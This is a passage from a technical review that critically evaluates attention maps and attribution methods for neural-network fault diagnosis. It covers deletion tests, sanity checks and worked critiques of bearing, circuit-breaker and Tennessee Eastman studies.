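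If gates do much worse than RISE on the same network, they have probably missed parts of the input that matter. But RISE finds important positions by dimming parts of the input towards zero, so a deletion test that also sets positions to zero favours it. RISE also isn't a reliable standard for every kind of data. Jia and colleagues found that it beat every built-in method on wafer maps but did worse than Grad-CAM on product photographs.

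### What to put in place of the deleted part

A network needs a complete input, so removing a reading means replacing it with something else. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value rather than a blur, because a good classifier can often guess small blurred regions from their surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because pasting a region onto a blank canvas creates sharp edges that might mislead the classifier into, for example, reporting an oval region as a balloon.

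Vibration signals have the same problem. Replacing part of a recording with zeros creates an abrupt edge on either side of the gap, and a network trained to detect knocks may react to those edges. Small differences in the replacement can matter too. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Integrated Gradients failed with black as the neutral colour but passed with the images' true background, a slightly lighter shade with red, green and blue values each of 20 out of 255. On wafer maps, Jia and colleagues found that switching from zeros to blur changed which network scored best.

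Zhang and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort the deletion and insertion tests. They built two versions of their colour-counting network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They ranked the attribution methods by each test's score and compared each ranking with the true one. For the version that ignores unfamiliar colours, the rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. For the unpredictable version, it fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, so the insertion ranking had almost no relation to the true one.

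Redundant evidence causes another kind of error. Zhou and colleagues consider a network that reports a fault if either of two signals is present. When both are present, removing one does not change the output, so the first signal removed appears irrelevant in the test. Similarly, the fault probability for an outer-race recording with about 18 impacts could stay high until most of them are removed. A correct map would then have a poor deletion score, although it might still beat a random order.

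Retraining the network after the removal avoids unfamiliar inputs, because the new network learns from data with the same parts missing. But retraining shows whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, not what the original network used. Suppose the original network relies on ringing near 2.9 kHz and the engineer filters it out. A retrained network may reach the same accuracy using the ringing near 3.4 kHz, which would wrongly suggest that the first band didn't matter to the original network.

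### When removal and planted truth disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether the maps that score well on removal tests also score well against planted features. They built eight two-class data sets of recordings with 150 time steps. The planted pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. It was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four data sets, and twice as long in the other four. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and explained the predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the effect.

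They scored each map against the planted window with AUC-PR′. They also removed as many time steps as the window contained, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and computed a degradation score:

DS = average of (P with lowest-ranked steps removed − P with highest-ranked steps removed)

The average runs over the removal steps, and a higher score is better. Removed values became either zero or random noise.

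The maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets when measured by AUC-PR′, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when measured by the degradation score. For one network trained on sine waves of different strengths, the occlusion maps had an AUC-PR′ of 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. Their degradation scores, with zeros as the replacement, were 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across data sets and classes.

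We can't tell from this which measure was wrong. Baer and colleagues note that a network may need only part of the window, such as the edge of a level shift, and a faithful map would then miss most of the mask. They also standardised their recordings, so the networks may have used the difference in background noise described above. Studies of fault classifiers should report scores separately for each class, because an average over healthy and faulty recordings can hide the fact that a method works for only one of them.

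Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used planted features to test the scores themselves. Class activation maps (CAMs) are a family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. The six image classes are filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, each shown on a crowded picture-book background. All classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to treat the shape's pixels as the correct explanation, though a network might still rely on corners or edges alone.

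The team produced maps with ten methods and measured how well each score correlated with the maps' similarity to the true shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation. It multiplies the image by the map and measures the drop in predicted probability, so a map that marks every pixel leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Even under a combined score that penalizes large maps, an uninformative map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel scored about as well as real explanations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

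ROAD, which resembles the degradation score but blends removed pixels into their surroundings, gave such maps low scores. Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with two other measures into a new score:

ARCC = 3 / [1/R + 1/C + 1/(1 − s)]

R is the ROAD score, C measures how little the map changes when recomputed on the masked image, and s is the map's size. ARCC had the highest correlation with the true shapes. On a second synthetic data set, which contains birds built from removable parts, ARCC did about as well as ROAD.

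ARCC's advantage may partly reflect the test images, which include very small shapes and so favor a score that is higher for small maps. A bearing fault produces impacts throughout the recording, so a correct map of it need not be small. ROAD may be the safer choice for such faults, but it depends only on the ranking of the map's values. When the researchers took the eighth root of every value in one map, which made it look much more uniform, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

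### Changing the attention module

Removing parts of the input shows which parts the whole network depends on, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. To isolate that effect, the tester has to change the gates while keeping the input fixed. A suitable measure is the change in the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

Replacing every gate with its average over many recordings tests whether the gates' variation between recordings matters. If the margins hardly change, the gates are effectively constant and cannot explain individual diagnoses. A large change shows that the network uses the variation, but not that high gates mark important features. It could also arise because the later layers were not trained on average gates combined with these activations.

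Shuffling reduces the second problem because it uses only gates that the module produced. The tester runs recording A with the gates from recording B, choosing B first from the same class as A and then from another. If only gates from another class change the diagnosis, the gates carry class information that the later layers use. Spatial gates need more care because impacts occur at different times in A and B, even when both recordings are of the same fault.

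Clamping one gate at a time tests the ranking. Setting a gate to zero removes its channel, so the fall in the margin measures how much the network relied on that channel for this recording. Setting the gate to its average keeps the channel and removes only the gate's deviation from that average. In the earlier two-channel example, setting each gate to zero would show that the ranking is misleading.

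*Gather-Excite* (2018) describes an experiment of this type on a module closely related to the SE block. When the researchers removed the channels with the lowest gates first, the network kept much of its accuracy early on. It lost accuracy much faster when they reversed the order. This is the most direct support for the feature claim, and it shows that gates carry some information about importance. But a channel with a gate near zero already passes on little, so removing it should do little harm. The experiment also shows only that channels with high gates matter more on average than channels with low gates. Ranking the channels correctly for a single diagnosis is much harder.

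Randomising a network's weights tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, did not change even though the network no longer worked. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

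The result of this test is partly predictable for CBAM. Its gates don't depend on later layers, so randomising those layers leaves the gates unchanged. Randomising the module and the layers before it is more informative. If the map still peaks at the impacts, it probably follows loudness.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. For the networks trained on shuffled labels, Integrated Gradients still outlined handwritten digits in a way that an analyst could mistake for a real explanation. If a map of a bearing signal marked the impacts after such training, the marks would have nothing to do with the diagnosis. A map that passes either check depends on the network or the labels, but it may still be wrong.

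### A protocol for a CBAM fault classifier

An engineer with a trained CBAM network for bearings could test the three claims in this order.

1. **Prepare the comparison.** Hold out whole bearings instead of random stretches of recordings, and train about five networks from different random starts. Choose one CBAM module and save its gates for a few hundred held-out recordings. Report every result by class.

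2. **Test the feature claim.** Set each channel gate to zero in turn and record the fall in the margin. Keep the spatial gates at their saved values, because CBAM would otherwise recompute them from the altered channels. Then compare the falls with the gates, both between channels in one recording and for the same channel across recordings. The feature claim fails if neither comparison shows a closer match than randomly reordered gates do. It also fails as an account of individual diagnoses if replacing all the gates with their averages leaves the margins almost unchanged.

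3. **Test the input claim.** Lay the spatial gates over the recording and delete stretches in order of their gates, once with zeros and once with noise like that between the impacts. Repeat with a random order, an order based on loudness, and RISE. The input claim fails if the gates do no better than the random order with either replacement. If they beat the random order but not the loudness order, the test gives no reason to think that they contain more than loudness. As a further check, train the same design on randomly labelled healthy recordings with planted bursts. If the network detects the bursts but its gates have an AUC-PR′ near zero, gates from this design can't be trusted to locate evidence.

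4. **Test the physics claim.** Mark the impacts, using the characteristic frequency to confirm their spacing, and measure how well the gates' ranking matches the marks. Shift the gate map by random amounts of time and measure again. The physics claim fails if the original map does no better than the shifted ones, or if the diagnosis survives when the engineer replaces the impacts with background noise. It also fails if the input claim has failed, however well the map matches the impacts. If each gate covers several impacts, the shifted maps may score almost as well as the original, and the engineer will need a module with finer time resolution to decide.

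## Evidence from machine vibration

Researchers present attention as an explanation most often when diagnosing faults in rotating machines. These machines are also well suited to checking such explanations, because a bearing's geometry fixes the rate at which impacts should occur. Several studies only display attention maps. Others compare the maps with characteristic frequencies to test whether the maps are plausible. Few change the input to test whether the network relies on what a map highlights, and those that do mostly use networks without attention modules.

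### Pictures of attention

*Interpreting network knowledge with attention mechanism for bearing fault diagnosis* (2020), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, describes a network in which convolutional layers feed several layers of gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent encoder. An attention module weights the signal segments that these units process. The researchers plotted the weights over the input and concluded that the model locates the discriminative information.

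A plot of attention weights shows which hidden states received the most weight. The evidence for the classification may lie in other segments, because each hidden state also carries information from neighbouring segments. Tutek and Šnajder's text experiments suggest that stacking recurrent layers makes this problem worse. Deleting the highest-weighted segments would test whether the classification depends on them.

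Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Network with Attention Mechanism and Visual Vibration Signal Analysis*, added the attention module CBAM to a network that classifies time-frequency images of bearing signals, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment. The network reached 99.81% accuracy, higher than without CBAM. The attention weights differed between fault types and severities, and the team produced Grad-CAM heatmaps to explain the diagnoses. They concluded that CBAM makes the diagnosis less sensitive to the signal's amplitude by shifting the emphasis to its distribution over frequencies.

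The accuracy figure is irrelevant to that conclusion, and Grad-CAM describes the whole network's response, not that of the gates. A direct test would be to make some impacts louder or quieter and check whether the diagnosis changes less with CBAM than without it. Even if it does, relying on the frequency distribution isn't necessarily an improvement, because that distribution depends on the machine's structure as well as the fault.

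In *Application of a Dense Fusion Attention Network in Fault Diagnosis*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a centrifugal fan under nine conditions, including imbalance, misalignment and loose bearings. Their network applies channel attention and spatial attention side by side. When the added noise had 6.3 times the power of the signal, the network classified 89.1% of recordings correctly, compared with 74.4% for a network with CBAM.

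Heavy noise hides the impacts, so the team didn't try to mark them. Instead, they plotted the features before and after four of the attention modules, and interpreted a positive difference as a strengthened feature and a negative one as a weakened feature. The module's own formula doesn't support this reading. It adds the weighted feature to the original,

x′ = x + px = (1 + p)x

where p is a softmax weight and therefore positive. The module can only make a feature larger in magnitude. A negative difference means that the feature was already negative and became more so. The changes are also small on average. In the first block, the spatial weights cover 512 positions and sum to 1, so the average change is about 0.2%.

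The team's other figures use t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional features in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. The nine conditions formed clearer clusters after each stage. One would expect this of any accurate classifier, and it doesn't connect a diagnosis to any part of the recording.

### The signal-energy objection

Even an attention map that peaks at every impact is weak evidence that the network relies on those impacts, because impacts are also the loudest parts of the signal. A convolution multiplies the readings by fixed weights, so louder readings generally produce larger activations, even if the weights are random. CBAM's spatial gates depend on the strength of those activations, so they can easily increase with loudness.

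Consider an outer-race recording in which the ringing has an amplitude of 5 for 2 ms after each impact, and the background has an amplitude of 1 for the remaining 7.3 ms. Squaring the signal gives an energy map without using a network. In this map, each impact has 2 × 25 = 50 units of energy, and the background that follows has 7.3. The impacts therefore account for 50/57.3 = 0.87 of the energy, although they occupy only 22% of the time.

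The spectrum of the energy map also peaks at the characteristic frequency of each fault, 107 Hz for an outer-race fault and 162 Hz for an inner-race fault, because the impacts occur at those rates. An attention map that follows signal energy will therefore match the correct frequency for both faults, even if the network distinguishes them in another way, such as by the pitch of the ringing.

A mismatch between the attention map and the impacts would be more informative than a match, because it would count against the physics claim. A match supports the claim only if the attention map does better than a map of signal energy. The fairest comparison is with the energy in the band where the structure resonates, because a network's first layer can easily learn to filter out everything else. Another option is to use recordings that contain something loud but irrelevant to the label.

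### Maps compared with fault frequencies

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, compared their maps with the characteristic frequencies. They used the Case Western recordings and their own recordings of cracked bearings, with ten classes in each. Their network has no separate attention module. It replaces the usual weighted sum in each convolution with a quadratic expression:

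y = (x · r + b)(x · g + d) + (x ⊙ x) · h + c

Here x is the stretch of signal under the filter, r, g and h are lists of learned weights, b, c and d are constants, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Apart from the constant bd + c, the expression equals x multiplied by a list of coefficients:

h ⊙ x + g(x · r) + gb + rd

The team treated the first two terms, which depend on the signal, as attention. They defined the map, which they call qttention, as the absolute value of the gradient of these terms. This gradient is presumably the change from one reading to the next, because the derivative with respect to x would be the same for every signal.

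The signal-energy objection applies to this map because both of its terms are proportional to x. Doubling the amplitude of a stretch of signal without changing its shape doubles the map's values there. The team observed that the map was lower for healthy bearings and followed the vibration's intensity in faulty ones. This scaling would produce both patterns even if the model had learned nothing about faults.

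The map also leaves out gb and rd, which do not vary with the signal. At the start of training, g and h are zero and d is 1, so the filter is an ordinary convolution and the map is blank, even though the omitted term rd accounts for the filter's entire response to the signal. After training, rd may still account for much of the response, and the map would not show this.

For an outer-race fault, the envelope spectrum of the first layer's map kept the fault's characteristic frequency and its next two multiples, while the shaft frequency was weaker than in the raw signal. For a ball fault, the characteristic frequency stood out in the map although it was hard to find in the raw signal. Liao and colleagues concluded that the network acts as a filter that adapts to the fault.

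An energy map of the raw signal would not show this, but simple filtering might. Before computing an envelope spectrum, analysts often filter the recording to the ringing band, which weakens the signal from slow shaft movements. Taking differences between neighbouring readings has a similar effect. At 12,000 readings per second, differencing strengthens a 3 kHz tone about 90 times relative to a 30 Hz tone. The envelope spectrum of a filtered signal would therefore have been a better baseline than the raw signal's.

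Liao and colleagues also gave the maps to a support vector machine, a simple classifier. On the Case Western recordings without load, its accuracy was 83.7% with raw signals and 90.2% with the maps. On the team's own recordings, it was 66.4% with raw signals and 81.0% with the maps. The maps therefore contain useful information about the faults, but the results don't show how the original network used it.

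In a control from the same experiment, the support vector machine scored about 10% on the first-layer output of an ordinary convolutional network, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yet the full network classified 99.9% of lightly noisy recordings correctly, and its later layers received only that output. The support vector machine therefore failed to extract information that the output contained, so such a score can reveal little about what information is in a layer's output.

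In *Interpretable Sensor Importance-Based Multi-Sensor Integration for Condition Monitoring of Rotating Machinery* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to explain why a network monitoring a water pump gave one sensor more weight than another. They mounted an accelerometer near each of the pump's two bearings and recorded healthy operation, inner-race faults and outer-race faults. A transformer processed each sensor's signal separately, and an attention module then gave each sensor a softmax weight. The team trained the network at shaft speeds of 20 and 30 turns per second and tested it at four speeds in between. Its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with about 92% for two earlier attention models.

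The average weight was 0.64 for the drive-end sensor and 0.36 for the other. Kim and colleagues considered this physically consistent because the fault's impacts are more prominent at the drive end. The weights would also differ in this way if they simply followed the strength of the impacts. Replacing each sensor's signal in turn would show whether the diagnosis depends more on the drive-end sensor.

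To investigate what the weights reflected, the team traced attention through the transformer's layers. They averaged each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the skip connection, and multiplied the results together. They then compared the spectrum of the resulting map over time with the characteristic frequencies. The spectrum peaked at the inner-race rate for inner-race faults and at the outer-race rate for outer-race faults. For the healthy pump, the drive-end map peaked at four times the shaft speed, which matches the pump's four-bladed impeller. An energy map could produce all these peaks, but the study doesn't include one for comparison.

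The spectra also give only weak support for the sensor weights. For the inner-race fault, the team pointed out that the drive-end sensor had the higher peak at the fault frequency. For the outer-race fault, the peaks were similar, so they pointed out that the drive-end sensor had fewer irrelevant peaks. Because the standard changes from fault to fault, almost any pair of spectra could justify the weights.

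The map may also be too coarse to show the inner-race rate. Each input has 4,000 readings, which last 0.2 seconds at the stated sampling rate, although the stated duration is 0.1 seconds. The transformer divides each input into 50 segments, so the original map has 50 values. Over 0.2 seconds, 50 values can represent rhythms of up to 125 Hz, and stretching the map to 4,000 points adds no information. If the pump's bearing had the same proportions as the Case Western one, its inner-race rate at 24 turns per second would be 130 Hz, which the map could not distinguish from 120 Hz. If the inputs lasted 0.1 seconds, the limit would be 250 Hz and this problem would not arise.

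### Attention matrices as proof of expertise

In *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted language models to classify bearing signals and reached an average accuracy of 98.49% on four public data sets. They concluded from the attention weights and gradients that the framework encodes "genuine bearing dynamics expertise rather than statistical co-occurrence".

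The final stage uses a six-layer version of the language model GPT-2 with ten input tokens. One token summarises 81 statistical features of the recording, eight represent segments of the signal, and one contains similarity scores between the recording and stored fault patterns. The team averaged the attention weights in the first layer and reported their ranges across fault types. Interpreting these ranges requires comparing them with the weights of a model that spreads its attention evenly.

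In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If it spreads its attention evenly, the tenth token gives each token a weight of 1/10. The segments are tokens 2 to 9, so their average weight on the feature token, which comes first, would be

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) / 8 ≈ 0.229

The table compares such even weights with the reported ranges, assuming the final stage keeps GPT-2's usual rule. For attention between segments, weights on later segments count as zero.

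| Attention | Reported weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the knowledge token to a segment | 0.106–0.118 | 0.100 |
| From the knowledge token to the feature token | 0.020–0.107 | 0.100 |
| From a segment to the feature token | 0.156–0.291 | 0.229 |
| From a segment to another segment | 0.072–0.088 | 0.078 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the weights in the first row as active checking of the signal against domain knowledge, but those weights are barely above an even share. The segments' attention to the feature token varies between fault types, but the weights in any trained attention layer would respond to the input, so this variation doesn't show that they follow bearing mechanics. The deployed model also runs without the knowledge token, so the weights in the first two rows don't exist when it diagnoses a machine.

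The gradients have a similar problem. The signal segments accounted for 71.5% of the total gradient for outer-race faults and 79.9% for ball faults, and the team compared these figures with 10%, which is the even share of a single token. If the figures add up all eight segments, their even share is 80%, and the segments received slightly less than that. The feature token received 24.7% for outer-race faults, more than twice its even share. On this reading, the model seems to rely unusually heavily on the summary statistics, not on the local impacts that the team emphasised.

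An earlier stage of the framework sets some attention weights by rule and gives the middle segments more weight when it flags a possible inner-race fault. Inner-race impacts repeat throughout a recording, so there is no physical reason for them to concentrate in the middle of an arbitrarily cut window.

### Networks that learn the test rig

Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues at the bearing manufacturer SKF directly tested what such classifiers use. They presented their paper, *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, at the 2021 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society. They trained two convolutional networks without attention modules, with about 70,000 and 6.5 million parameters, on spectrograms of half a second of vibration. Each row of a spectrogram shows how the strength of one frequency changes over time. The networks correctly classified 94.8%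 and 96.9% of the test examples from the Case Western recordings, which the researchers divided into 12 classes by fault location and size.

Grad-CAM highlighted horizontal bands at the frequencies where the machine resonates. To test whether the networks also used changes over time within those bands, the team removed these changes by replacing each frequency row with its average, and accuracy hardly fell. When they instead scaled every row to the same total energy, which removes differences in strength between frequencies but keeps the changes over time, accuracy fell sharply for most classes.

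Liefstingh and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the average frequency profile of each class, which depends heavily on how the particular rig transmits vibration from the bearing to the sensor. When they clustered the Grad-CAM maps for a given defect, the clusters matched the sensor positions. A network also labelled random noise as an outer-race fault with high confidence, although noise contains no regular impacts.

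SKF's own recordings, of outer rings with grooves 0.1 to 8 mm wide, showed the same pattern. Neither network correctly identified any recording of the undamaged bearing in that data set, even though both scored above 0.8 overall, where 1 is perfect.

Removing time information was a limited test, because the spectrograms contained little usable rhythm to begin with. Each column summarises 256 readings, or 21.3 ms, and a new column starts every 10.7 ms. Outer-race impacts are 9.3 ms apart, so every column blends at least two of them. The experiment shows that these networks don't need the timing of impacts, but a network might still use the timing if its input preserved it. Spectrograms this coarse are common in the literature, so the finding probably applies to many published models.

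The networks kept working when the rows contained only averages, and this result is more convincing than the collapse after the rows were scaled. Both edits produce inputs unlike the training data, which may explain part of the collapse but can't explain why the networks kept working.

A frequency profile can contain real signs of damage. Liefstingh and colleagues note that a defect can alter a machine's resonances, which might account for the high accuracy. But the profile of one rig does not apply to another, and they cite work by Smith and Randall showing that the assembly of the Case Western rig affects the vibration more than the bearing defect does. The emphasis on frequency that Zhang and colleagues credit to CBAM could therefore mean that the module helps the network recognise the rig.

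### Leakage between training and test data

A network that has memorised a rig or a recording can still score highly on test data from the same source. This is called leakage, and many methods of preparing bearing data make it likely. For example, Liao and colleagues recorded 561,152 readings for each class of their own data set. They cut 1,000 windows of 2,048 readings from random positions in each recording, then split the windows into 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing.

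Two windows overlap if their starting points are less than 2,048 readings apart. For a given test window, the probability that a random training window overlaps it is about 4,095/559,105, or 0.73%. With about 500 training windows per class, the probability that at least one overlaps is

1 − (1 − 0.0073)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Almost every test window therefore shares readings with the training data. On average, about 84% of the readings in a test window also appear in some training window.

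Avoiding overlap between segments isn't enough to make the test data independent of the training data. Wang and colleagues cut about 20,000 segments from 233 Case Western files, or about 86 per file, and used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five. Unless they kept each file's segments in the same fold, the training data included other segments from almost every test file. Kim and colleagues ran a harder test by using new pump speeds, but they made only one recording per condition and used the same pump and faulty bearings as in training.

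Vieira and colleagues' results on unseen bearings show how much leakage can affect accuracy. Its effect on explanations is less visible, because it changes what a successful test of the attention map means.

Suppose a network has memorised one bearing's ringing near 3 kHz, and a map over frequencies peaks there. If that band is deleted from a leaked test window, the network no longer diagnoses the fault, so the deletion test correctly shows that the map is faithful. But the test does not show that the ringing is specific to that bearing rather than typical of outer-race faults. A map over time can mislead in the same way, since a network can recognise the exact shape of an impact from training.

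The remedy is to compute the maps on bearings left out of the network's training and report them with its accuracy on those bearings. If accuracy falls sharply while the maps still highlight the impacts, attention to the impacts was not enough to identify the fault.

### Attribution methods designed for vibration

Chen and colleagues built a simulation for *CS-SHAP* that addresses the signal-energy objection. Each recording contains two series of impacts, and all the series have similar amplitudes. One series rings at 1.5 kHz, repeats 50 times a second and appears in every class, so it is strong but doesn't help with diagnosis. In the first fault class, the other series rings at 2.5 kHz and repeats 100 times a second. In the second, it rings at 3.5 kHz and repeats 125 times a second. In healthy recordings, its frequencies are random. They also added noise as strong as the signal.

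A convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test recordings correctly. An energy map would highlight the series of impacts that the classes share as strongly as the series that identifies the fault. Shapley values over frequencies correctly gave the shared series no credit. Grad-CAM and Shapley values over time worked poorly because the impacts occur at different moments in each recording. None of the attention studies above includes a shared series like this, although it would be easy to add one.

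The method that Chen and colleagues propose combines two kinds of frequency in one map. It computes a spectrogram, squares its magnitude and then takes a second Fourier transform along the time axis:

C(f, α) = Fourier transform over t of |S(f, t)|²

S(f, t) is the spectrogram's value at frequency f and time t. Each point on the map gives the pitch of the ringing, f, and the rate at which it repeats, α. An outer-race fault in the Case Western data appears near f = 3.4 kHz and at α = 107 Hz. The software calculates Shapley values for the points on this map and converts each altered map back into a signal for the network to classify.

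Having both axes resolves some ambiguities. In the Case Western recordings, inner-race and ball faults ring at similar frequencies, around 3.3 to 3.5 kHz. Shapley values over the ordinary spectrum were both positive and negative in this band for the same diagnosis. The combined map separated the two components because the inner-race component repeats at the inner-race rate. This makes the explanation more specific, but on real recordings the team had to identify each fault's signature themselves. They acknowledge that such explanations often lack an objective standard and rely on human judgement.

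To speed up the calculation, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, consider only two of the many possible subsets for each element i:

φᵢ ≈ ½ {[v(U) − v(U without i)] + [v(i) − v(∅)]}

U is the complete set of elements, ∅ the empty set and v the expected output, as in the Shapley formula. The first bracket measures the effect of removing the element from the recording, and the second measures the effect of adding it to typical background recordings. The number of steps therefore grows only in proportion to the number of elements.

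The second bracket matters because a diagnosis can depend on something absent from the recording. In the simulation, removing elements from a recording of the second fault showed that this fault's series of impacts was important to the diagnosis. Adding elements to background recordings showed that the absence of the first fault's series also supported the diagnosis. Attention weights cannot represent this absence, since a module can weight only what is in the recording.

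SHEP agreed with a sampled estimate of the Shapley values more closely than two methods that only mask or scale parts of the input. The approximation can still be inaccurate when evidence is redundant. If any one of 18 impacts were enough to make the diagnosis certain, each would have a Shapley value of 1/18. SHEP would give each one a value of ½ × (0 + 1) = ½, for a total of 9 instead of 1. The ranking would be right, but an engineer could not read the values as shares of the diagnosis.

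### Testing maps against random deletion

Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, tested their maps by altering the input. A circuit breaker interrupts the current in a power line, and its spring-driven mechanism vibrates briefly when it opens. The team used three accelerometers and a microphone to record 340 openings of one breaker under normal conditions, with the spring too tight or too loose, and with a degraded damper. A network without an attention module learned to reconstruct healthy recordings. An algorithm then grouped the network's internal features into five clusters, and a small classifier learned to predict the cluster.

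The team used Integrated Gradients to find the parts of the spectrogram that determined each cluster. They replaced up to 30% of the spectrogram with zeros, either in order of attribution or at random, and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. The change was clearly larger when they followed the attributions. This is better evidence than any of the attention studies above provides, because it shows the classifier is more sensitive to the highlighted parts than to randomly chosen ones.

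However, random order is an easy standard to beat. Much of a spectrogram contains little vibration, so deleting the loudest parts first might also have beaten random order. An even better comparison was already available, since Hsu and colleagues had calculated the difference between each typical faulty spectrogram and a healthy one. If deleting the parts with the largest differences first had changed the confidence just as much, the attributions would have added little beyond what the subtraction already showed.

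The experiment also shows how recording conditions can affect an explanation. At one stage of the analysis, the healthy recordings split into two groups, which matched blocks of measurements from different days. The team suggests that temperature or gas pressure may have changed between them, and notes that healthy and faulty recordings differed considerably more than these two groups did. But the team also recorded the faults in blocks, so conditions on the day may account for some of the differences between faults. Deleting parts of the spectrogram can't show whether the classifier relies on the fault or on those conditions, because its confidence would fall in the same way in either case.

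## Evidence from process sensors and system logs

Other conditions can change along with the fault in a real machine, as they may have done in the circuit-breaker recordings. In a simulated plant, the experimenter switches on one disturbance at a chosen moment and keeps everything else the same, so researchers can check the cause given in an explanation against the simulator's settings.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

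The standard benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. *Robust and Interpretable Deep Learning Fault Diagnosis in Complex Chemical Processes* (Ewuzie, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a reactor that turns gases A, C, D and E into two liquid products, G and H, and releases heat. A condenser cools the output and a separator splits it into vapour and liquid. A compressor returns the vapour to the reactor, and a stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid.

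The data have 52 variables: 41 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and chemical compositions, and 11 settings that controllers adjust, mostly valves. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses a version with a test recording of 960 samples for each of 21 faults, taken three minutes apart. The fault starts at sample 161, after eight hours of normal operation, and lasts for the remaining 40 hours. The faults include sudden steps, random variations, a slow drift and sticking valves.

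### Cause, response and evidence

In Fault 11, the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor varies randomly. None of the 52 variables measures that temperature. The variation changes the temperatures of the reactor and of the cooling water leaving it, and a controller compensates by adjusting the cooling water valve. The better the controller works, the less the reactor temperature changes and the more the disturbance shows in the valve position.

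A classifier may need another set of variables, because it only has to tell the faults apart. Fault 4 is a step in the same inlet temperature, and Fault 14 is a sticking cooling valve. All three affect the same control loop, so the classifier has to separate them by their pattern over time or by their effects elsewhere in the plant. Many variables are also redundant. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) found that as few as 10 of the 52 variables could match or beat the full set. A variable outside those ten could still be the closest one to a fault's cause.

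They then applied five causal-discovery algorithms to the variables with the highest Shapley values, and the graphs highlighted the same cooling and separation systems. Because they selected the variables this way, the graphs couldn't include a cause that the classifier didn't rely on.

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses Integrated Gradients and Shapley values to explain a recurrent classifier. For faults that affect the reactor, the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling valve dominated the explanations. An operator can use this ranking to find the right part of the plant, but not to tell whether the water became warmer or the valve stuck.

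For Fault 8, a random change in the composition of a feed stream, Integrated Gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature first, while Shapley values ranked the compressor's work first. Both methods gave low scores to the measurements of A, B and C in the reactor feed, which are closer to the disturbance. The classifier still recognised the fault with 99% accuracy. Gravanis and colleagues considered the Shapley ranking more informative because its top variables departed further from normal. Those departures show that the variables responded to the fault, but not that the classifier relied on them.

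### Reading root causes from CBAM

*SCCAM* makes the most direct claim that an attention module can find a root cause. The model's input is a table with a row for each of the 22 continuously measured variables and a column for each time step. It excludes the compositions and the valve settings.

Two convolutional layers process one reading at a time, so each cell of the feature map still belongs to one sensor at one moment. This avoids the usual problem of filters that mix all the sensors. CBAM then applies its gates, and the team averages the result over the 32 channels:

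M(i) = (1/32) Σₖ s(i) gₖ Aₖ(i)

Here s(i) is the spatial gate at cell i, gₖ is the gate for channel k, and Aₖ(i) is the activation. Averaging M over time gives each variable a score, and the highest-scoring variable is taken as the root cause. The ranking therefore uses gated activations instead of gates alone, but it still leaves out what later layers do.

The team trained the network on normal operation and ten Tennessee Eastman faults, but checked the rankings for only two of the faults. They took the correct answers from an earlier study, which named the stripper temperature for Fault 10, a random variation in the temperature of a feed, and the reactor temperature for Fault 11. Both of the named temperatures are responses to the disturbance. The third case was a steam-valve fault in a stirred tank heater with five variables.

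The expected variable came first in all three cases, both in the average over test samples and in one randomly chosen sample per fault. Random rankings would put the expected variable first in all three averages about once in 5 × 22 × 22 = 2,420 attempts. But the team didn't report rankings for the other eight faults. They also didn't report how often the ranking was right for individual samples, which would have been useful because they had trained the network on only 20 examples of each fault and it classified 72.2% of the Tennessee Eastman test samples correctly.

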